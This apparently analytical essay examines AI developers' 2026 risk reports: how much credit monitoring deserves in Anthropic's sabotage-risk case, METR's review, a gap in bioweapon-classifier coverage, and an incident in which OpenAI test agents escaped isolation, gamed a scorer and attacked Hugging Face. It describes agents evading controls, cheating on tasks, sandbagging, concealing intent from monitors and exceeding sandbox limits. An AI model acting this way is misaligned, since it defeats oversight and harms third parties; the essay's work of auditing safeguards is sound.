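In February, much of that barrier was an offline monitor for Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit code and run commands. For more than 90 per cent of employees, an AI supervisor checked at least 10 per cent of these actions, each time also reading everything the model had done earlier in the session. If 10 per cent of actions are sampled at random, the supervisor has a 10 per cent chance of reading a harmful command if it comes last in a session, and about a 69 per cent chance if ten more commands follow it.

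The supervisor flagged 91 per cent of 187 synthetic attacks in a pilot test and did better in three smaller tests. In real use, it raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model filtered out common false alarms, another tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested the filter or the whole process, so the 91 per cent figure applies only to the supervisor. Anthropic did not monitor outside customers' use of the model for sabotage, apart from receiving reports that people chose to send.

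Anthropic rates monitoring as a moderate factor for five pathways, a weak factor for three, and a strong factor for none. Its summary table seems to count detection twice for self-exfiltration. The table lists monitoring as a moderate factor and "high odds of detection" as another, but the longer discussion gives no separate reason for the second. Anthropic also relies on other AI developers and governments to notice clumsy behaviour on their own systems. It rates this as a moderate factor for developers and a weak one for governments, with almost the same explanation for both.

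### The same records as evidence and as a barrier

Monitoring can serve as both evidence and a barrier without being counted twice. The risk is the chance that a model would attempt sabotage multiplied by the chance that an attempt would succeed. Clean records from early use lower the estimated chance of an attempt, and a test in which the monitor catches planted attacks lowers the estimated chance of success. Anthropic has both kinds of evidence.

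The multiplication gives the wrong result if the monitor misses one kind of behaviour every time. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 dangerous models that a developer might have trained. Of these, 800 misbehave conspicuously, and each period of monitoring catches 95 per cent of them. The other 200 misbehave quietly, and each period catches only 5 per cent of them. The average catch rate across all 1,000 models is 77 per cent.

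| Stage | Conspicuous models left | Quiet models left | Total left | Credit factor for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any monitoring | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | – |
| After a pilot period | 40 | 190 | 230 | 4.3 |
| After weeks of public use | 2 | 181 | 183 | 1.3 |
| After monitoring as a barrier | 0 | 171 | 172 | 1.1 |

A developer that applied the average rate at every stage would expect 12 dangerous models to remain, but 172 do. By the time monitoring acts as a barrier, nearly all the remaining models are the quiet kind, and monitoring's credit factor is 1.1 instead of 4.3. To avoid this mistake, the developer would have to estimate the barrier's detection rate for models that had already passed the pilot period without an alarm.

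Anthropic acknowledges that a model might engage in diffuse sandbagging, doing poor work without ever reasoning about it in text, which would leave the monitor nothing to find. It therefore rates monitoring as weak and relies on its strong rating for lack of propensity. But that strong rating comes partly from the pilot records, where the same behaviour would have been just as hard to see. The case is better for code backdoors, because staff review most important code before using it, and a reviewer can find a flaw without seeing the model's reasoning.

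Claims 3 and 4 also share the premise that Opus 4.6 is poor at acting in secret. Anthropic tested this with SHADE-Arena, in which a model must complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on an assigned one. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18 per cent of runs when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic infers that a model with this level of skill at concealment and a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". That is reasonable if the model has to succeed many times. If attempts are independent, it would succeed five times in a row only about once in 5,300. But a plan that needed only one success would work nearly one time in five. Some runs may also have failed because the model got the side task wrong, without the monitor detecting anything.

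A companion test was meant to measure whether the model could misbehave so rarely that the misbehavior would appear in wide use but not in testing. This ability would most weaken the evidence from a pilot period. Anthropic had no confidence in the test's result because it had not managed to draw out the model's full ability.

Anthropic says a SHADE-Arena score above 60 per cent would give it clear reason to doubt the safeguards. At that level, a model would succeed five times in a row about 8 per cent of the time. This threshold works as a capability limit for monitoring itself, since above it the earlier evidence about the barrier would no longer be enough.

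### METR's verdict

Anthropic sent its report to the testing organisation METR on 11 February, then answered more than two dozen questions and supplied a revised version on 3 March. METR assessed the revised version in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and agreed that the risk is very low but not negligible. METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones because of the revisions, but two major ones remained.

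METR's first major objection concerns evaluation awareness. It thought Opus 4.6 could recognise many of the artificial scenarios in the alignment tests, so good behaviour in them is weaker evidence than it appears. METR wanted an analysis of how often the model recognised a test and how this affected its behaviour. It also pointed to misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. For example, in its own tests of how long a task models can complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR was therefore uncertain about claim 3. It also considered the case weaker for diffuse sandbagging, data poisoning and decision sabotage, the three pathways for which Anthropic had rated lack of propensity as strong.

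Anthropic had anticipated some of this. It ran most of its important tests both normally and with a technique that suppresses the model's internal signs of recognising a test. It also argued that records of real use during the early pilot made the problem manageable for this model. That answer is fair, but it relies more on monitoring and less on the tests. If the tests are unreliable, the pilot records become the main evidence that the model is safe, and the barrier also depends on monitoring.

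METR's other major objection is that Anthropic gave little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR noted that five of them had first answered otherwise, including two who said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them and recommended more rigorous tests.

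Anthropic also told METR privately that Anthropic's SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at concealment but slightly more worried that other experiments had errors nobody had noticed. Their agreement let Anthropic veto publication of the review, but METR mentions only one change that Anthropic requested, which was to reword a minor point. METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the February version, which assesses Anthropic's work as METR first received it.

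### Weeks of public use

METR adds that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of capability. This evidence is relevant to both objections, because public users create situations that no tester planned and may find abilities that the tests missed. Because it comes from different observers, it also adds to the evidence from Anthropic's pilot.

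But without monitoring for sabotage among outside users, a lack of major incidents means only that nobody reported one. The lack of reports is good evidence against reckless behaviour that many users would notice, but much weaker evidence against a hidden flaw in a company's code, which might do no harm for years. A model that misbehaves quietly would look safe in the pilot records, in public use and in the monitor's results.

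The evidence also came too late to support the original release. A developer could use it to justify keeping a model in service or relaxing restrictions on it. To use it for the next model, the developer must show that the two models are similar, as Anthropic tried to do for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in claim 1. METR thought the changes in scale and training might be too large for evidence from the older model to be strongly reassuring about the newer one. Anthropic says this kind of argument cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe.

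### Why a weak capability bound puts more weight on monitoring

Serious sabotage requires a model to try, to be capable enough and to get past the safeguards. If the developer cannot show that the model lacks the ability, more of the protection has to come from the safeguards and from the model not attempting sabotage.

Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious sabotage and puts the chance that its model would try at 5 per cent. If good tests leave only a 2 per cent chance that the model is capable enough, the risk without monitoring is 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. Monitoring then needs a credit factor of 10. If the tests are weak and the developer cannot justify an estimate below 50 per cent, the risk is 1 in 40 and the required factor is 250. Monitoring would then have to avert 99.6 per cent of the harm, which is impossible if it covers less than 99.6 per cent of dangerous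 actions.

The actual situation would probably be worse, because a model more capable than its developer believed might also be better at avoiding detection. Monitoring would then be less effective when the developer needed it more.

METR recommended raising Claude Code monitoring coverage from 10 per cent towards 100. For a harmful command at the end of a session, 10 per cent coverage limits the credit factor to 1.1 even if the supervisor never makes a mistake. Wider coverage removes that limit, but does not help with actions that the supervisor reads and fails to recognise as harmful.

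### Catching one attempt in twenty, or the first

METR (2026) separately tested Anthropic's monitoring and concluded that it would very likely catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model within days or weeks, but that it was much less likely to catch any particular attack.

The value of such a monitor depends on how many attempts the model needs to cause harm. Suppose the monitor has a 20 per cent chance of detecting each attempt, independently of the others, and staff always stop the model after the first alarm, in time to prevent the harm. If the model needs *n* attempts, the chance that the monitor misses all of them is 0.8^*n*, so the credit factor is 1 / 0.8^*n*, or 1.25^*n*.

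| Attempt that does the harm | Chance of detection by then | Credit factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | 1.25 |
| 5th | 67% | 3.1 |
| 10th | 89% | 9.3 |
| 20th | 99% | 87 |

If the first attempt does the harm, this monitor reduces expected harm by only a fifth, even though a developer could truthfully report that it has a 99 per cent chance of detecting a model that makes 20 attempts. An offline monitor might reduce expected harm by less than that, because its alarm could come after the damage.

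The 99 per cent figure also assumes that the monitor's chance of detecting each attack is independent of the others. The average could be 20 per cent because the monitor always detects one kind of attack in five and never the others. A model that used the same method 20 times would then have an 80 per cent chance of never being caught, and the factor would stay at 1.25.

Several of Anthropic's ratings reflect this difference. Anthropic expects that catching even a small share of targeted sabotage attempts would be enough, because staff could then search for the others and undo most of the damage. For a rogue deployment, it warns that "even one successful launch could have serious consequences" and rates monitoring as weak. Its reasoning about targeted sabotage depends on an effective search after the first detection, but Anthropic had not evaluated how well its investigations would find a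 misaligned model's other actions.

### The Mythos Preview report

Two months later, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had released to only a small group of outside customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separates the chance that the model attempts harm from the chance that an attempt succeeds. It describes the evidence for these two estimates as "often independent", but tests of the model's ability to act in secret support both, and records from monitored use help support the first. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models.

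Anthropic also lowered its rating of monitoring from moderate to weak for data poisoning and self-exfiltration. It lowered its rating of lack of propensity from strong to moderate for diffuse sandbagging and data poisoning, and from moderate to weak for rogue deployment, because Mythos Preview sometimes ignored restrictions to finish a task. But monitoring had improved since February. For most staff and the most common tools, one monitor now checked every response that included extended reasoning, and another checked a sample of prompts and responses together.

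The company admitted errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, one of which also affects the case for Opus 4.6. During training, a fault let the reward system read the model's private reasoning in about 8 per cent of episodes. Rewards that depend on this text could teach a model to leave things out of it. Anthropic had said in February that its training did not directly encourage models' reasoning to appear in any particular way. After METR had finished its reviews, the company disclosed that the same fault had affected Opus 4.6.

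If the fault made a model better at hiding its intentions, it would weaken the pilot evidence, the tests of concealment and the barrier all at once. Anthropic did not know how much the fault had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that there was some effect. It argued that none of the errors posed a significant safety risk at this level of capability, but accepted that the same standard would not be enough for more capable models.

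Some results suggest that tests and monitoring miss different problems. Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code only after people had used it across several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this model, but the monitor detected its harmful behaviour. A developer needs to know how monitoring performs on cases that evaluations miss, and this result is close to that measurement. But it is a single case, and Anthropic had not trained the model to hide what it was doing.

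Early use inside the company also revealed more worrying behaviour than the tests had. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how risky the model was when it first gave staff access. It then added training to discourage the behaviour. This makes later records without such behaviour harder to interpret, because the training might have removed only the visible signs. Anthropic replied that it had not used the monitors as training targets and had made the new training exercises unlike its tests. It also had not rewarded the model for completing tasks in those exercises, because doing so might have encouraged better concealment.

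The monitoring also had weaknesses. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts of staged attacks into a day's traffic, the filtering stage passed on four for review. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the later stage brought neither to a researcher's attention. Both would count as successes in a detection rate that covered only the first stage.

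Anthropic gives a mathematical reason to expect repeated attempts. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with probability *p*. For large *n*, the chance of exactly one attack is at most about 37 per cent, which it reaches when *p* = 1/*n*. The model therefore has at least about a 63 per cent chance of attacking either never or more than once.

But this figure includes the cases with no attack, in which monitoring has nothing to prevent. With *p* = 1/*n* and many opportunities, the model never attacks in about 37 per cent of cases, attacks once in 37 per cent and attacks more than once in 26 per cent, so 58 per cent of the cases with any attack involve only one. If the monitor catches each attack with a probability of 20 per cent, it catches at least one in only about 29 per cent of the cases with any attack. When attacks are rarer, the share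 with only one is even larger. If the model makes an average of one attack in every ten periods of use, about 95 per cent of the periods with an attack have exactly one.

The calculation therefore does not show that a model that attacks once will probably attack again. Anthropic's better evidence for that claim comes from tests in which the model was poor at choosing good opportunities or keeping to a chosen low rate of action. Anthropic also limits the argument to harm it could reverse, and says offline monitoring is unsuitable for actions it could not undo.

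### The August 2026 model

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed the eleven-month gap in filtering contractor traffic, which affected a separate rating for chemical and biological misuse.

Anthropic now sets out a formal model for misalignment. It separates misalignment that arises unintentionally from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers. It also separates harm through the eight pathways from harm by other routes. It divides unintended harm through the pathways into three kinds and treats each as a product of factors, which are essentially how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would lead to, and how likely mitigation is to fail.

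| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it exists | Chance that mitigation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain contexts | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with likelihood | Low |

Detection is a separate step in the argument that mitigation will work, not a separate factor in this product. For reversible harm from internal use, other than diffuse sandbagging, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would make several attempts, many of them where monitors could see them, and that staff would probably detect at least one and would then limit the harm. Apart from the repeated attempts, these steps correspond to the coverage, detection and response in the credit factor.

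The evidence for the factors still overlaps. Anthropic's most important premise is that its models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. This premise lets Anthropic treat a lack of warning signs as evidence that unknown misalignment is unlikely, and also makes detection more likely if that conclusion is wrong.

Treating the chance of misalignment and the chance that mitigation fails as independent can understate the risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the premise is false. If it is true, the chance of pervasive misalignment is 0.1 per cent and mitigation fails 10 per cent of the time. If it is false, the figures are 2 per cent and 90 per cent. Multiplying the average chance of misalignment (0.29 per cent) by the average failure rate (18 per cent) gives a risk of about 1 in 1,900. Calculating the risk for each case and weighting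 it by the probability of that case gives 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.9, or about 1 in 530, which is more than three times as high.

Anthropic considers mitigation likely to work against misalignment that is known or limited to certain contexts, but only somewhat likely to work against pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. For that case, it relies mainly on the misalignment being very unlikely. Anthropic is right to give monitoring less credit there, but its ratings are in words, so readers can't tell whether the reduction is large enough. Anthropic also says that an attack by OpenAI agents in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made it less confident in part of its argument that such misalignment is unlikely.

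## Anthropic's eleven months of unfiltered and unlogged contractor traffic

Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that for eleven months these classifiers had not run on the traffic of about 50,000 contractors. The failure was unrelated to whether its models were misaligned.

The contractors worked on human feedback platforms, where people talk to a model and rate its answers so that the company can improve it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The contractors produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of roughly 2,700 per contractor. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations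 with the model, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

### One flag switched off two safeguards

The contractors' traffic carried a flag, a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and the log of classifier alerts, so no alert from this traffic could reach a reviewer. Anyone looking for a harmful conversation later would have had to search the raw transcripts.

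On the contractors' traffic, the flag that disabled blocking always disabled later review as well, so neither layer gave any protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when both layers are working, the classifiers block 90 per cent of harmful requests and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the rest in time. Together they let through 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent, so an assessor would give them a credit factor of 50. On the contractors' traffic, their combined factor was 1. In the beta-factor model that plant engineers use for shared failures, this corresponds to a β of 1, because the two layers always failed together.

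The effect on the company's overall risk depends on how much of the dangerous use went through the contractor platforms. If that share is *s* and the safeguards work everywhere else, then

credit factor = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/50)

A share of 1 per cent lowers the factor from 50 to about 34, and 10 per cent lowers it to about 8.5. As with any unmonitored channel, *s* may be much larger than the platforms' share of ordinary traffic.

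The flag switched off logging as well as blocking. If it had switched off only the blocking, reviewers would probably have found the fault quickly from the log. Anthropic later had a model search the old conversations, and it picked out 1,197 of them, or about 25 a week. Most came from Anthropic's own teams and from red-teamers, but a reviewer who saw any of those requests in the log would have had a reason to ask why it wasn't blocked.

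### What Anthropic credited in February

The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its previous *Risk Report* (2026). The company said the report assessed its "activities as a whole", including models it ran only internally. The report listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls as separate protections for Anthropic's more capable models. The access controls included manual vetting of any user Anthropic exempted from the classifiers.

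| Protection | What Anthropic described in February | On the contractor platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Run on the more capable models; red-teamers and a bug bounty test them | Did not run |
| Offline monitoring | A separate protection | Received no classifier alerts |
| Vetting of exempt users | Manual | Left to outside vendors, often with weak screening |

In effect, 50,000 people had an exemption that Anthropic's rules reserved for users it had vetted. Many of the vendors could not have screened out even CB-1 threat actors. CB-1 is Anthropic's label for the threat from existing chemical and biological weapons, and it expects that threat to come from individuals or small groups with limited resources. The Next Web also cites a footnote in which Anthropic concedes that, before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

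The flag did not cause the weak screening, but the two problems may have a common origin. Exempting internal use from the filters is reasonable if everyone who has the exemption is a trusted employee. But Anthropic's systems treated the contractors as internal, which turned off the filters for people the company had never checked. The flag could not have removed the model's training to refuse harmful requests, although contractors may sometimes have worked with versions whose training was unfinished.

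Anthropic now says that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In an earlier account of the same protections, Anthropic analysed their effectiveness through large-scale red-teaming, automated evaluations, a bug bounty and its speed in fixing jailbreaks. These tests could not have revealed the oversight, because they measure how well a classifier performs on the traffic it sees. A classifier could pass them all even if a large group of users bypassed it completely.

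### Which rating changed

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, it corrected that rating to "low" for the same period, because the February assessment had left out the contractor platforms. According to ai.rud.is, the non-novel rating was the one that changed. The rating for novel weapons was already low, with substantial uncertainty, and stayed the same.

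Press accounts can confuse readers because Anthropic raised its misalignment rating by the same step as its weapons rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports only the misalignment change, which Anthropic attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents and not to the contractor traffic. The misalignment change was a new rating for August, whereas the weapons change corrected the rating Anthropic had published in February.

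The accounts also differ slightly on the wording of the corrected February rating. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives it as "low but not negligible", and The Next Web as "low". *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, also gives it as "low", but uses "low but not negligible" for Anthropic's August summary of biological risk. Both wordings are one step above the original February rating of "very low".

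Anthropic made this correction even though it found no evidence that a contractor had misused the model. A risk rating describes what could have happened under the safeguards in place, so the risk can have been higher than first rated even if no misuse occurred.

### The search through old conversations

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message a person had sent on the platforms during the eleven months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

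| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | No manual reading reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, but they identified a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

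The check was weakest for red-teamers. The Next Web reports that a red-teaming job would have given a threat actor the access they needed. That person's conversations would probably be among the 378 that Anthropic attributed to red-teaming, and staff read only 30 of those. If five of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66 per cent of the time. Finding no misuse in such a sample would rule out only 35 or more cases among the 378, at 95 per cent confidence.

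Even that calculation assumes staff could recognise misuse when they saw it. A red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous material, so a request from someone who wanted to use the answer could look exactly like one from someone testing the filter. To tell them apart, Anthropic would need other evidence, such as whether the requests matched an assigned exercise or one person kept returning to the same technical problem.

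The model may also have missed conversations because of how it searched. If it classified people's messages without the replies, it could have missed an ordinary-looking question that got a dangerous answer. If Anthropic recorded only the transcripts that the model rated high risk, no one would have read the doubtful cases. The 1,197 flagged transcripts amount to about nine for every million exchanges.

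### What finding nothing proves

Suppose a search catches each harmful conversation with probability *d*, independently of the others. If there are *n* harmful conversations, the chance that it misses all of them is

chance of finding none = (1 − *d*)^*n*

If *d* is one half, the search would miss all of four conversations about 6 per cent of the time and all of five about 3 per cent of the time. Finding none therefore rules out five or more at 95 per cent confidence, meaning that if there had been five, the search would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The probability that fewer than five exist also depends on how likely misuse was to begin with, so it need not be 95 per cent.

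| Chance of catching each harmful conversation | A clean search rules out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 or more |
| 50% | 5 or more |
| 20% | 14 or more |
| 5% | 59 or more |
| 1% | 299 or more |
| 0% | Nothing |

Fewer than five harmful conversations among 133 million exchanges would be an extremely low rate, but whether even one serious case got through matters more, because one successful weapons project could account for nearly all the expected harm.

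The independence assumption is also doubtful, because one person may disguise a whole project in the same way. If the search misses every conversation disguised that way, finding none gives no information about how many there were.

A search that finds nothing can still make misuse as a whole look much less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the search there was a 10 per cent chance that one contractor had misused the model in three conversations. If the search had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each one, finding nothing lowers the 10 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. But if half of such contractors would disguise their requests in a way the search can never detect, finding nothing lowers it only to about 5.9 per cent, and disguised misuse accounts for nearly 90 per cent of that. Repeating the search with the same model would hardly lower the chance further.

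Anthropic could estimate *d* for at least some kinds of request from its own records. Its red-teamers had sent harmful biological requests on these platforms, so the company could count how many of them Sonnet 5 flagged. The result would apply mainly to requests that were as openly harmful as theirs. To estimate *d* for disguised requests, Anthropic could ask a separate team to write conversations that conceal a harmful purpose, insert them among the old transcripts and see how many the search finds.

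### Anthropic's case that the real harm was small

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, because the search was clean and the conversations were mostly short. According to ai.rud.is, the length matters because a person needs sustained, repeated help over weeks to make meaningful progress towards a biological weapon.

That is a good reason to expect little harm from someone who asked a few questions out of curiosity. It is a weaker reason to expect little harm from someone who returned every day, because many short conversations can add up to sustained help. Contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, and some must have had far more. A better test would group the conversations by person and look for a project that developed over weeks, as some monitors of customer traffic already try to do.

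thezvi accepts that prolonged help is usually more dangerous but disputes that brief help is safe. A would-be attacker might already be able to complete most of a project and be stuck on one technical problem, which a single good answer could solve. This objection applies best to people with some training. For a novice, who would face many such problems, Anthropic's reasoning is stronger.

thezvi points out that very few people want to make such weapons and that those who do face many other barriers. A person who took a contracting job for this purpose would also have needed to guess or discover that the filters were off. These are better reasons to expect little harm than the clean search, because they don't depend on how well Sonnet 5 recognises a disguised request. But they have nothing to do with monitoring, so they don't justify giving it any credit.

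### Other gaps that nobody has found

Anthropic also wrote that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi considers this the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route around them instead of using a jailbreak.

A second incident on the same platforms supports that view. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, including about two in which it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the full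 response time includes the weeks in which nobody at Anthropic knew. The company reported that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

Even after the company has fixed the known gaps, monitoring should get less credit because there may be unknown ones. Suppose the safeguards from the earlier example have a factor of 50 wherever they run, and that 10 per cent of dangerous use would pass through an unknown gap. The factor is then 50 without a gap and about 8.5 with one. An assessor who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of such a gap should use a factor of about 40. If finding a similar gap leads the assessor to raise that chance to 20 per cent, the factor falls to about 25.

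The assessor has to average the expected harm in the two cases and then convert the result to a factor. With a 20 per cent chance of a gap, averaging the factors instead would give 42, which is far too high.

In this example, checking coverage would also raise the factor more than improving the classifiers would. Halving the share of harmful requests that get past the company's safeguards where they run would raise the factor only from 25 to about 34. Checking its channels well enough to bring the chance of an unknown gap back to 5 per cent would return the factor to 40.

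### How a developer could verify coverage

The gap existed from the day the safeguards launched, so a tester could have found it at launch by sending a known harmful request through the contractor platforms and checking whether the classifiers blocked it and an alert reached a reviewer. Running that test every day on every channel would also catch faults that appear later. Plant engineers require similar functional tests before they credit a protection layer with reducing risk.

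A developer can also watch for channels that produce unusually few alerts. If red-teamers regularly use a platform and it produces no alerts for a month, the monitor has probably stopped working. This check needs a complete list of the channels through which people can reach a model, and a traffic count for each channel that does not depend on the monitor. The list would have had to include the contractor platforms, which Anthropic had not thought of as a source of risk.

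Anthropic does publish monitoring coverage by type of traffic for its own staff's use of Claude. According to ai.rud.is, its monitors check all responses with extended reasoning from the most common agent software, 25 per cent of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, and 0.2 per cent of certain other traffic. Even a perfect monitor that reads 0.2 per cent of independent actions earns a credit factor of only 1.002. An assessor can use these figures to set a maximum for each channel, but they are still the company's description of how it configured its monitoring. Like the description Anthropic had of its biological safeguards in February, they don't confirm that the system works as described.

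On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A similar control on the feedback platforms could have rejected the internal-use flag when it appeared on a contractor's traffic. Separate settings for blocking and logging would also have helped, because staff sometimes have good reason to turn off a filter but rarely need to stop logging what it would have caught.

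Outsiders could check some of this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the risk reports. The Next Web and thezvi both note that it had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps.

Anthropic could search for past misuse only because it had kept the contractors' transcripts. It is moving towards keeping data for 30 days for customers who use its most capable models. Some customers have until now had agreements under which it keeps none. If a channel with 30-day retention had an eleven-month gap in monitoring, data from about 9 per cent of that period would remain to search when someone found the gap.

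## Agent incidents of 2026 in which testing and monitoring failed together

On Anthropic's contractor platforms, monitoring failed because of a misplaced software setting. In July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring had to deal with AI agents that were actively evading their controls. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and about 700 of the agents in the test joined an attack on Hugging Face's real systems. OpenAI's security tools had raised an alarm about such agents two weeks earlier, but the company did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

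### What the agents did

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it. In its *Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have not been solved by any model, and that some of these may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more they turned to methods that broke the rules.

Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they all installed software from the same internal server, Artifactory. They used it to leave messages for one another, and they found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed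 there were among the 198 that no model had solved.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the answers the scorer would accept, but they believed it would also check the record of each run to see how they had got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version made no such check. While researching the scorer, the agents found Hugging Face credentials exposed online. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production machines and copy four private code repositories.

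Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on this investigation. Their agreement excluded assessing how well the safeguards and OpenAI's response worked, so the account of who noticed what comes mostly from OpenAI.

### When OpenAI noticed

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another during training and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
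| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software server | A security tool flagged network scanning. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server | Responders investigated the outage, found the takeover and rebuilt the server. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
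| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | A security alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI found the link, told Hugging Face and blocked new ExploitGym runs |

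The first sighting inside OpenAI came about 46 days before the break-in, and the June alert came 14 days before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and, by its own account, cut off the intruders on 13 July. OpenAI learned of its part when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The programmer Willison (2026) highlights this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

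The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own research systems, six days after the last activity against Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face's investigators, who had found the address of an OpenAI server in their records.

Containment was also slow compared with the agents. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version.

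### Coverage, detection and response in July

During the tests, OpenAI monitored network traffic, account activity and service health. It had turned off the classifiers that block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised action, were not running either. OpenAI says its monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, not research runs.

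The behaviour monitors therefore had no coverage and a credit factor of 1. The security tool covered and detected at least some of the activity in June, and responders discovered that the agents were using the server as a message board. A developer that measured only detection would have recorded this as a success, but the run continued, so the response prevented nothing and the factor for that alert was also 1. Responders investigated this alert, unlike the unhandled alerts in Yang's calculation, but then made the wrong decision.

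OpenAI does not explain the advice to let the run continue. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so staff may have taken the alarm as a sign that the test was working. If so, the test made the monitoring less effective, because staff had an innocent explanation for the alarm.

OpenAI has since replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the real breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The result suggests better coverage and detection, but Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. OpenAI also knew the incident well by the time it expanded the monitors, so catching the same behaviour again is weak evidence that they would catch unfamiliar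 behaviour. A replay also cannot show that staff would have stopped the run, the step that failed in June.

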